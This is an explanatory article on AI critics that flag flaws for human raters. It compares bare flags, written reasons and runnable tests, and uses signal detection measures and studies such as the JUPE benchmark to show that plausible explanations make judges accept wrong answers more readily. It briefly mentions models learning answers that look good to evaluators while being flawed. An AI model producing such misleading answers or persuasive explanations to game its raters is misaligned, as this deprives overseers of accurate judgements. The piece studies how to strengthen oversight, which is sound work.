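# AI critiques for human judges: bare flags, written reasons and checkable evidence

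## What is an AI critique, and what can accompany a flag?

An AI critique is a text in which an AI model, called the critic, points out possible flaws in a piece of work to help a person judge it. The work might be a computer program, a summary, an answer to a factual question or a scientific paper, and its author is often also an AI model. The person who judges the work, with or without the critic's help, is the rater. Most critiques contain several flags, each a claim that one particular thing is wrong. The rater has to decide whether to believe each flag, and the decision may depend on whether the flag comes with an argument, a quotation, a failing test or nothing.

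### Why people judge AI output, and why they need help

Much of this judging happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare several answers to the same question and mark which is better. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly, so errors in the comparisons end up in the chatbot. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. People also judge AI output to measure the quality of finished models, and the same errors distort those scores. They also judge it in code review, a practice much older than chatbots, in which a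 programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it enters a shared program.

All of this assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, which has become less and less true of AI output. OpenAI reported in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's mistakes had grown so subtle that the people it paid to compare answers had trouble spotting them. The contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes writing a review of one answer, usually a short one. They still missed bugs, partly because they did not know the software libraries involved.

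In code review, volume is also a problem. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Handing some of the reading to a critic may not solve this. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. This is consistent with the fact that someone still has to read the flags, but it doesn't prove that AI review has no effect, because the teams with the worst backlogs may be the first to adopt it.

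The case for critics assumes that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one, so a critic can help by searching for bugs and leaving the rater only to verify them. Saunders and colleagues stated this assumption when they trained models to criticise summaries, and McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with a critic named CriticGPT.

Verifying can be slow as well, though. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own code, recalled several occasions when a comment on her code looked wrong to her, and only after an hour of digging did she find that it was right. A blog post with the same title, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), puts the trade-off into a formula. The value of showing a flag to a programmer is

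P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where each C is a cost: the damage that a true flag averts, the effort of checking the flag, and the harm that a false one does. Suppose a flag has an 80% chance of being correct, would save an hour of later repairs if correct, and would waste half an hour if false. If checking it takes an hour, the sum is 48 − 60 − 6, or minus 18 minutes, and the programmer would be better off never seeing it. If checking takes two minutes, the sum is plus 40. So a justification that shortens the check can turn a useless flag into a useful one without making it any more likely to be true. What the formula leaves out is whether the rater reaches the right verdict at the end of the check.

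### Three flags on one line of code

A small example, mostly taken from McAleese and colleagues, makes the different cases easier to keep apart. A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. The answer is:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

In Python, `[]` is an empty list, and the inner pair of brackets creates exactly one. Multiplying by n repeats that same list instead of making new ones. When printed, the result of `n_lists(3)` looks like three empty lists, as a correct answer would, but all three are the same object, so an item added to one also appears in the others.

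Now imagine that a critic raises three flags:

- Changing one of the lists changes all of them.
- The function's name is vague.
- The function crashes when n is 0.

The flag about shared lists is true, and serious for anyone who wanted separate lists. The complaint about the name is a nitpick, a point that is true but too minor to affect the judgement of the work. The crash is a hallucinated flaw, a problem that does not exist: according to the Python documentation's *Built-in Types*, repeating a list zero times simply gives an empty list. (McAleese and colleagues show the shared-list and naming flags in an illustration of their method. The crash is an invented addition.)

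A rater who accepts a hallucinated flaw believes something false about the work, while a rater who accepts a nitpick believes something true and goes wrong only by giving it weight. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, built this distinction into a study of peer review in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of research papers. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. They rated its significance only if it was correct, and judged whether the evidence supplied with it was sufficient only if it had at least some significance. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on significance 60% of the time. Part of that gap arises because significance had three levels and correctness had two. Still, it seems likely that whether a criticism is a nitpick has a less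 settled answer than whether it is true, and experts will probably go on disagreeing about it.

### From bare flag to failing test

The critic can deliver the shared-list flag in at least six ways. The table orders them by how much the rater must trust the critic, from most to least, assuming the rater takes whatever step each format allows.

| Format | The shared-list flag in that format | What the rater still takes on trust |
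|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | Changing one of the returned lists changes all of them. | Everything, unless the rater works out a check alone |
| One-line reason | The same, "because the multiplication repeats one list instead of making n lists". | That Python behaves this way |
| Argued prose | "Python creates the inner list once. Multiplication then fills the outer list with n references to it. A caller who adds an item to the first list will find it in every other list. The user asked for n lists, so this is a bug." | Each factual step, and that the steps add up |
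| Quoted evidence | The flag, with the line of code and a sentence on repetition from the Python documentation: "items in the sequence s are not copied; they are referenced multiple times". | That the quotation is genuine, which the rater can look up, and that it applies to this line |
| Counterexample | "Call the function with n = 2 and add an item to the first list. The second list now contains it too." | The reported result, until the rater tries it |
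| Failing test | A short program that performs those steps and reports an error if the second list is not empty. | That the test demands what the user wanted |

The failing test might look like this:

```python
def test_lists_are_separate():
    lists = n_lists(2)
    lists[0].append("a")
    assert lists[1] == []
```

Written reasons, whether one-line reasons or argued prose, argue for the flag, and a rater can assess them only by following the argument. A quotation, a counterexample and a failing test are checkable justifications, because each lets the rater test the flag in a short step without trusting the critic. A counterexample is a specific input or case on which the work gives a wrong result. A failing test is also executable evidence, meaning a computer can run it.

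The order is least certain in the middle of the written reasons. Argued prose shows more of the reasoning than a single line does, but it also contains more claims that might be false, and a tired rater may trust more of them. Bare flags also differ in how precise they are. "Changing one of the lists changes all of them" is specific enough that a competent programmer could test it in seconds, while "There is a bug in the second line" is just as bare but much less useful. The precision of a flag's wording therefore matters separately from what accompanies the flag, and researchers who change both at once in an experiment cannot tell which one helped.

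Real critiques mix the formats, and some mixtures look more checkable than they are. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code under review, but the quotation only shows the rater where to look. Quoting `[[]] * n` locates the alleged flaw but, unlike the sentence from the Python documentation, gives no evidence of whether it exists. Kim and colleagues give an example that combines more kinds of support. An AI reviewer objects that a paper's numerical method may fail on certain inputs, and it supports the objection with a sentence from the paper, two lines of the paper's code and a warning from a software library's documentation, each followed by a comment. The comments also describe a counterexample, reporting that the code produced an error when run on such an input. A reader can check the quotations quickly, but has to trust the reported run or repeat it.

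A critic may also check its flags before the rater sees them. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes Anthropic's code reviewer, in which AI agents look for bugs and then try to verify them to filter out false positives. This filtering may well raise the share of flags that are true, but on its own it gives the rater nothing new to test.

The other two flags show what written reasons and evidence can and cannot do. A critic can easily write a plausible reason for the crash flag: "Repeating a list zero times is an invalid operation, so the function raises an error whenever a caller has no items to store." To somebody who does not know Python well, this reads much like the argument for the true flag. But the critic cannot produce a working counterexample, because the function returns an empty list for n = 0, and anyone who tries it will see that. Evidence hardly helps with the nitpick.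 The critic can quote the function's name and the rater can confirm that it is vague, but this does not settle whether the vagueness matters.

### Two hypotheses about reasons

There are two rival accounts of how a justification affects a rater. One, the checking hypothesis, is that it gives the rater something to check. Another example from McAleese and colleagues shows how this could work even for a one-line reason. A function should open files only inside a directory named `/safedir`, and the code tests whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that users could get around the test by giving another directory a similar name. A rater who reads that can confirm the flaw by thinking of a path such as `/safedir2/notes.txt`, which begins with the right characters but lies outside the directory. A rater told only "this path check is insecure" would have to find the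 workaround alone. If justifications usually work this way, raters who see them should accept more of the true flags and fewer of the false ones.

According to the persuasion hypothesis, reasons make any flag more believable, whether it is true or false. A fluent argument sounds knowledgeable, and a rater with many items left to judge may notice that reasons were given without checking them. If so, raters should accept more true flags and more false ones. Both hypotheses predict that raters will catch more real flaws, so a study containing only real flaws cannot distinguish between them.

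Both hypotheses could also be right, for different formats or different people. The paragraph about the crash at n = 0 might lead one rater to run the code and another to accept the claim without checking. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests, based on a feasibility study, that a detailed AI critique can also influence which issues human supervisors attend to, an effect neither hypothesis covers. A rater could then judge every flag correctly and still miss a flaw that the critic never raised.

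A rater can misjudge a flag in two ways. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when the person would have done better alone. For example, a rater over-relies on the critic if they would have passed some correct code but mark it down after reading about an imaginary crash. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. Under-reliance means failing to use AI advice that is right, as Trębacz would have done if she had dismissed those comments on her code in the first minute instead of spending the hour on them. Telling raters to be more suspicious reduces over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. Checkable justifications are attractive because they could reduce both, if the checking hypothesis holds.

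The evidence needs careful handling because in most studies of AI explanations, the AI system recommends an answer and explains why it is right, and the experimenters record whether people accept it. A flag is advice to reject. Someone who is too easily persuaded by explanations will accept bad work when the AI recommends it and reject good work when the AI flags it.

Flags also differ from answers in what it takes to prove them. An explanation of why a program is correct has to cover every input the program might receive, but one input is enough to show that it is wrong. This is a reason to expect checkable evidence to help more with flags than with answers, although logic alone is little guide to what busy people do when they read a critique. Experiments on explained answers can show that people sometimes believe an AI system because it gave reasons. Only experiments with false objections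 can measure how often people would believe a false objection because it came with reasons.

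## How can better checking be told apart from readier acceptance?

An experimenter who wants to separate the checking hypothesis from the persuasion hypothesis needs a mix of true and false flags, and has to know which are which. Every verdict then falls into one of four cells:

| | Rater accepts the flag | Rater rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is true | Right: the rater learns of a real flaw | Wrong: the rater dismisses a real flaw |
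| Flag is false | Wrong: the rater believes in a hallucinated flaw | Right: the rater dismisses a false alarm |

The two cells in a row add up to 100%, so one number per row is enough. The valid-flag acceptance rate, H, is the share of true flags that the rater accepts, and the false-flag acceptance rate, F, is the share of false flags accepted. "Accept" means agreeing that the flag is correct, so nitpicks belong in the top row.

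If a justification raises H and lowers F, raters are checking better. If both rise, the result is harder to interpret. For example, if written reasons raise H by 15 percentage points and F by 20, raters may have become worse at telling true flags from false ones, or they may be as good as before but more willing to accept flags. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much F should rise with H when only willingness changes.

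### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, offers a way to separate better checking from readier acceptance. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute the theory's main quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

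The theory pictures each flag as striking the rater with a certain degree of convincingness. True flags are more convincing on average, but both groups vary, and they overlap: some hallucinated flaws sound very plausible and some real ones sound silly. The rater accepts whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. A justification can therefore do two different things. It can pull the two groups apart, which makes them easier to tell from each other, or it can lower the cut-off, which lets more of both through. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the distance between the groups. The criterion, c, measures where the cut-off lies:

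d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A rater who accepts 84% of true flags and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means that the rater accepts true and false flags at the same rate, which is no better than accepting flags at random. A c of 0 means that the cut-off is midway between the groups of true and false flags. A negative c means that the rater accepts flags readily, and a positive c means that the rater accepts them reluctantly.

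The formulas assume that both groups form bell curves of the same width. Real judgements may not fit this assumption, so a small difference in d′ between two formats is weak evidence of better checking. Rates of 0% and 100% also have no z, so d′ can't be calculated from them directly. If a rater accepts all 60 true flags, researchers commonly enter 59.5 instead of 60.

### A hundred flags in three formats

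Suppose a critic raises 100 flags, 60 true and 40 false. One group of raters sees the flags alone, a similar group sees them with written arguments, and a third sees them with tests the raters can run.

| | Bare | With prose | With a runnable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (true flags accepted) | 70% (42 of 60) | 85% (51 of 60) | 90% (54 of 60) |
| F (false flags accepted) | 40% (16 of 40) | 60% (24 of 40) | 10% (4 of 40) |
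| Correct verdicts | 66 | 67 | 90 |
| Flags accepted in total | 58 | 75 | 58 |
| Share of accepted flags that are true | 72% | 68% | 93% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.56 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

With prose, the raters accept nine more true flags and eight more false ones, a net gain of one correct verdict. Accuracy therefore rises slightly, but discriminability is unchanged, so the raters are no better at telling true flags from false ones. They now accept 24 false flags instead of 16, and a flag they accept is less likely to be true than before. The prose only lowered their cut-off for accepting a flag, and the experimenter could presumably have got the same result with bare flags by telling the raters to be more lenient.

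The runnable test changes d′ itself. The raters accept more of the true flags and only a quarter as many of the false ones.

Subtracting F from H avoids bell curves and gives 30 points for bare flags and 25 for prose, which would suggest that prose made the raters worse. Yet from bare flags to prose, accuracy goes up and d′ stays the same. The three measures disagree because each assumes something different about how H and F change when only the raters' willingness to accept changes, though signal detection theory at least makes its assumption explicit.

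Accuracy has a further weakness, which is that it depends on the critic as well as on the rater. Keep the same H and F, but let the critic be worse, with 40 true flags and 60 false ones. Raters with bare flags now give 64 correct verdicts and raters with prose give 58. The raters are behaving exactly as they did before, yet the prose has gone from slightly helpful to clearly harmful. (Whether one would ever want the more lenient raters also depends on what each kind of error costs.)

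### Why accuracy, agreement and trust cannot settle it

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) work out the general relation between following AI advice and being right. They distinguish the quantity of reliance, which is how often people follow an AI system's recommendations, from its quality, which is whether they follow the right ones. They wrote about yes-or-no recommendations in general, but their distinction applies to flags if accepting a flag counts as following the advice and rejecting it counts as overriding the advice.

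For any given quantity, the framework gives the range of possible accuracy. In the example above, raters accept 58 of 100 flags when the flags are bare. At best, all 58 would be true and the raters would have rejected all 40 false flags, for 98 correct verdicts. At worst, they would have accepted all 40 false flags and only 18 true ones, for 18 correct verdicts. How often raters agree with the critic is therefore a very poor measure of how well they judge. The raters with the runnable test also accept 58 flags, but they get 90 verdicts right, compared with 66 for the raters with bare flags.

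Accuracy fails in a different way, because explanations with very different effects on human judgement can produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two imaginary explanations for an AI system that is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people follow half of its recommendations at random and make the right decision in 50% of cases. Both explanations raise this to 60%. With one, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct recommendations.

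If an AI system is right more than half the time, a person who has no idea which of its recommendations are good will, on average, become more accurate by following more of them. In the 100-flag example, accepting half of the flags at random gives 50 correct verdicts on average, and accepting all of them gives 60. Such a person cannot expect to beat the AI system, but may do so by luck. In a simulation of 100 decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues found that someone who blindly followed 95% of the advice from a system with 60% accuracy had about a 31% chance of scoring higher than the system.

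The paper that introduced the framework also applies it to a 2021 study of interactive and static explanations, in which the AI system was right about 67% of the time. With static explanations, people followed 86% of its recommendations. The paper's breakdown implies that they followed about 85% of the correct recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so their heavy use of the advice reflected no ability to tell good recommendations from bad.

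Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance, called Q, which runs from 0 for the worst possible choices at a given level of adherence to 1 for the best. The three formats in the example score 0.60, 0.64 and 0.90, so Q, like accuracy, puts prose slightly ahead of bare flags. This happens because Q measures different things for the two formats. For bare flags, it equals the share of false flags that raters reject, 24 of 40. Once raters accept more flags than there are true ones, as they do with prose, it equals the share of rejections that are correct, 16 of 25. The distinction between quantity and quality of reliance is sound, but d′ and c seem to be better measures of it here.

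Asking raters how much they trust the critic does not help much either, because trust is an attitude and can differ from how much they rely on the critic in practice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, people's trust in the AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This links trust only to agreement, which can reflect good or bad judgement, as the two groups with 58 accepted flags show. Trust may also be a consequence of accepting more. When participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) saw an explanation from a language model, they accepted more of the AI system's answers and trusted the system more than when they had only the source document. One interpretation in that study is that people noticed themselves accepting the answers and inferred that the system was accurate.

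The mismatch can also run the other way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had no feedback, their ratings of an adviser still partly reflected its quality, even though their reliance on it did not track its quality at all. They had noticed something was wrong but followed the advice anyway, so a questionnaire would have overstated how selectively they relied on it.

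### Two measurements on people

Better checking does occur, and signal detection analysis can detect it. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy rose, but the training session contained 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might merely have learned to answer "AI" more often. The signal detection analysis mostly ruled this out, because d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved only 0.12 towards answering "AI", a shift that was not statistically significant.

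The pattern for AI advice is less encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It looked only at cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI system's, because someone who already agreed with the advice has not relied on it. People adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, meaning that people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and were also reluctant to change their minds. Four of the datasets included conditions with explanations, which showed no clear overall pattern in either measure. These results concern advice about an answer. A rater reading a flag may have formed no opinion on the point beforehand, and could well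 be less reluctant to accept it.

### A measured case with AI judges

The closest real data to the invented prose column comes from JUPE ("Judge Under Plausible Explanation"), an October 2026 benchmark. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images. The judges are models, and the explanations defend an answer instead of attacking one, so the benchmark demonstrates the method but supports no firm conclusion about people reading flags.

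Signal detection theory appears to fit language models fairly well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written, and the experimenters varied how common they said AI texts were. This should change a judge's willingness to answer "AI" (the criterion) but not its ability to tell AI texts from others (d′). In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not already at one extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times.

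The main part of JUPE has 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, supplied one answer to each, of which 84 were correct and 96 wrong. The judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose between four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues kept all of this fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation:

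- A plain justification, written after the fact to explain why this is the answer.
- A chain of thought, meaning the reasoning that the model produced together with the answer.
- A deliberately persuasive version, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.
- A vacuous text, which talks about "key visual elements" in general and says nothing about the item.
- A mismatched text, which is the reasoning for a different question from the same field.

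The vacuous and mismatched texts are controls. They show what happens when a judge receives something in the shape of an explanation that does not support the answer. The averages over the 14 judges were:

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
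| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain justifications and by 13.8 with chains of thought. They also accepted more of the correct answers. Most of the change came from a shift in the criterion towards acceptance, which on average was well outside the range of chance. The average change in d′ was small, and its 95% confidence interval included zero for every type of explanation. For plain justifications the interval ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest improvement or a modest loss remains possible. Deliberate persuasion lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than ordinary explanations did, and among the 41 techniques the amount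 of rhetoric was unrelated to the size of the fall.

Almost none of this would have been visible from accuracy alone, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though its rate of rejecting wrong answers dropped by 8 to 10 points.

The controls suggest that judges became more lenient because the explanations supported the particular answer. If any accompanying text had this effect, the vacuous texts should have had it too, but they made judges slightly stricter. The vacuous texts also show how often verdicts change without a supporting explanation. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" with no explanation, the judge accepted 10% with a vacuous text and 36% to 39% with a plausible explanation.

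The mismatched texts show why a test needs both correct and wrong answers. They raised the rejection of wrong answers from 42% to 75%, which would have made them look like an aid to scrutiny in a study with only wrong answers. But the judges rejected more answers of both kinds, including more than half of the correct ones. Overall accuracy would also have been misleading. It rose three points, to about 61%, because the set had more wrong answers than correct ones and so favored judges who rejected more of everything.

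The same reservation applies to one of JUPE's results. Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers to see whether explanations sway judges who know better. The judges got 93% of these questions right when they answered for themselves, yet persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. This is good evidence that ignorance doesn't fully explain why judges are swayed. But without correct answers for comparison, we can't tell whether the judges became more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

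Another test is relevant to flags that only point at something. On a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when given no explanation and 57.5% when given a plain one. When the experimenters also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, judges rejected 50.3%. The box correctly marks a real object but gives no evidence that the object is the right answer. CriticGPT's quotations from the code under review are similar in this way. It would not be very surprising if such pointers made human raters more credulous too, but this is an open question.

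Twelve of the 14 judges became readier to accept answers when given plausible explanations. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro became very slightly stricter, by about the same amount whether the text was plausible or vacuous, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna's results looked like better checking. With plain justifications it rejected more of the wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer of the correct ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%), and its d′ rose by 0.50. However, its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the vacuous texts, which contain nothing to check, so more than half of the apparent benefit may have come from the mere presence of text. On the separate set of pictures, Luna too became readier to accept wrong answers.

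## Do written explanations make people accept wrong AI advice?

Written explanations often make people accept wrong AI advice, although the effect tends not to show in average accuracy. Most experiments on people find an effect in the same direction as JUPE's results with AI judges, but its size varies and there are some clear exceptions. In all of these experiments the explanation supports the AI system's advice, so they provide only indirect evidence about flags.

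### An AI system no better than its users

By 2021, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI systems in these studies were more accurate than the people they advised. In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with explained recommendations, but the AI system alone was right 87% of the time. People could therefore have scored higher just by agreeing with it more often.

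Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing test items on which the AI system did about as well as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The AI system was right on 84% of the reviews, while people working alone in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The third task used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI system scored 65% and people in the pilot studies 67%. About 100 people took part in each condition, each judging 50 reviews or answering 20 questions. They learned after every item whether they had been right, and they earned bonuses for accuracy. The comparison group saw the AI system's recommendation and its confidence. This is a demanding baseline because participants could already take low confidence as a sign that the advice may be wrong.

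Only the LSAT task tested written reasons. The explanations in the review task were highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation, which are closer to quotations. The LSAT explanations were written arguments of at most two sentences. Those for the correct answers came from a preparation book, and a researcher wrote similar ones for the wrong answers.

People who saw the AI system's recommendation and confidence classified 89% of the beer reviews correctly, which beat both the AI system and people working alone (82%). When the interface also explained the recommended answer, they scored 88%. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved on showing the recommendation and confidence alone. Some versions also highlighted or argued for a second answer, either every time or only when the AI system was unsure. Doing so only when the system was unsure made people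 agree with it less in those cases, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The flat average hid two opposite changes. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so lower accuracy on wrong recommendations means that people accepted more of them.

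The pattern was weaker for the book reviews, where explaining the recommendation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI system was wrong. People could easily see most of its mistakes on books, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the feedback taught participants to distrust it. In a sample of participants' descriptions, 30% of those judging books said they had mostly ignored the AI system, compared with 11% on the LSAT. The paper gives no significance tests for its split between right and wrong advice, so the evidence for this well-known pattern is weaker than the evidence that overall accuracy did not improve.

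### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost anything, including a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that the models are not guaranteed to be correct, so users have to decide for themselves whether to trust an answer.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. The 320 participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The other groups also read explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

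The researchers had committed in advance to the hypothesis that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI system more and get fewer cases right, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, and only the neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often than they did with no explanation. The effect of the mildly persuasive explanations was close to significant, while the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Similarly, in JUPE, deliberate persuasion swayed the AI judges no more than an ordinary explanation did.

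People followed a mostly correct AI system more often, yet they did not become more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues interpret this as a loss of discernment. They may be right, but a shift in people's criterion for agreeing with the AI could also explain it.

The clearest exception comes from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It reports three studies on students, two of which used visual puzzles where the solver finds the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the smaller of these two, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the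 explanation.

So the explanations made these students more confident but not more accurate. They do not seem to have pushed them towards wrong answers, though. When students had initially disagreed with the AI system and it was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. With 27 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

The second puzzle study divided 100 students into five groups. Students who read explanations from the language model scored 57.0%, compared with 53.5% for those who saw only the AI system's answer. When the AI system was wrong, students who read explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, while students who instead saw the probability that the AI system assigned to each option did so 37.5% of the time. The first version of the paper used this contrast as its main example of explanations hiding errors, but a revised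 version under a new title reports that the differences in recovery from errors were not statistically significant.

The result was very different on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues assigned 80 students to four groups and gave each student ten questions. The AI system got six of the ten right.

| Shown with the AI system's answer | Chose its answer when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
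|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped whether its answer was right or wrong, as the checking hypothesis predicts. The gain is large, but the evidence on wrong advice is limited. Each group had 20 students, who all saw the same four wrong answers, so a couple of badly argued explanations could account for much of the difference. The third column also counts only students who found the right answer, so some of the improvement may have come from students who would have rejected the AI system's answer even without an explanation, but chosen another wrong one.

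Bansal and colleagues, however, found the opposite on the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems and are hard to apply to shapes, but this can't explain why two LSAT studies disagree. The participants differed (online workers in one study, science and engineering students in the other), as did the writers of the explanations and the baselines. LSAT questions give people a chance to check, because everything needed to assess the argument is in the question. Perhaps the students checked and the online workers mostly did not.

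Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, report a smaller exception. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which unaided people do little better than chance. Participants answered first, saw advice that was right for half of the reviews, and could then change their answer. Some also saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which had been told which verdict to justify and could have justified the opposite one just as easily. These explanations slightly improved accuracy and made people somewhat better at keeping a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. A flimsy reason for changing an answer may persuade people less than no reason at all, but the experiment did not test this.

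The language models in these experiments are old by late 2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may give better arguments for the mistakes they still make, and it isn't obvious which change matters more. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with newer models' output and did not expect newer models to change the result substantially.

### Placebo explanations and corrupted forecasts

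If explanations work by giving people something to check, an explanation of the wrong case should be useless or harmful. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers. A statistical model forecast a household's electricity use for 60 weeks. The language models wrote a short narrative from the numbers behind each forecast and later judged the forecasts. Across five experiments and 2,730 judgments, the narratives did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, including estimating how far off a forecast was and predicting how it would change if an input changed.

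In the placebo experiment, some forecasts came with a narrative about a different week. Judges estimated the size of the error correctly 45.0% of the time with no narrative, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content, but the rise with the wrong narrative just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

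This also seems to conflict with JUPE, where mismatched explanations made judges much more likely to reject an answer. The likely reason is that an explanation of a different question is obviously out of place, while two narratives about the same household's electricity use probably read much alike. The two placebos therefore probably test different things.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to people who must notice flaws. The researchers corrupted some of the inputs, making past consumption look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, so that the resulting forecasts were unreliable. Judges had to label each forecast as reliable or unreliable:

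| | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts called reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts called reliable | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| c | −1.1 | −1.6 |

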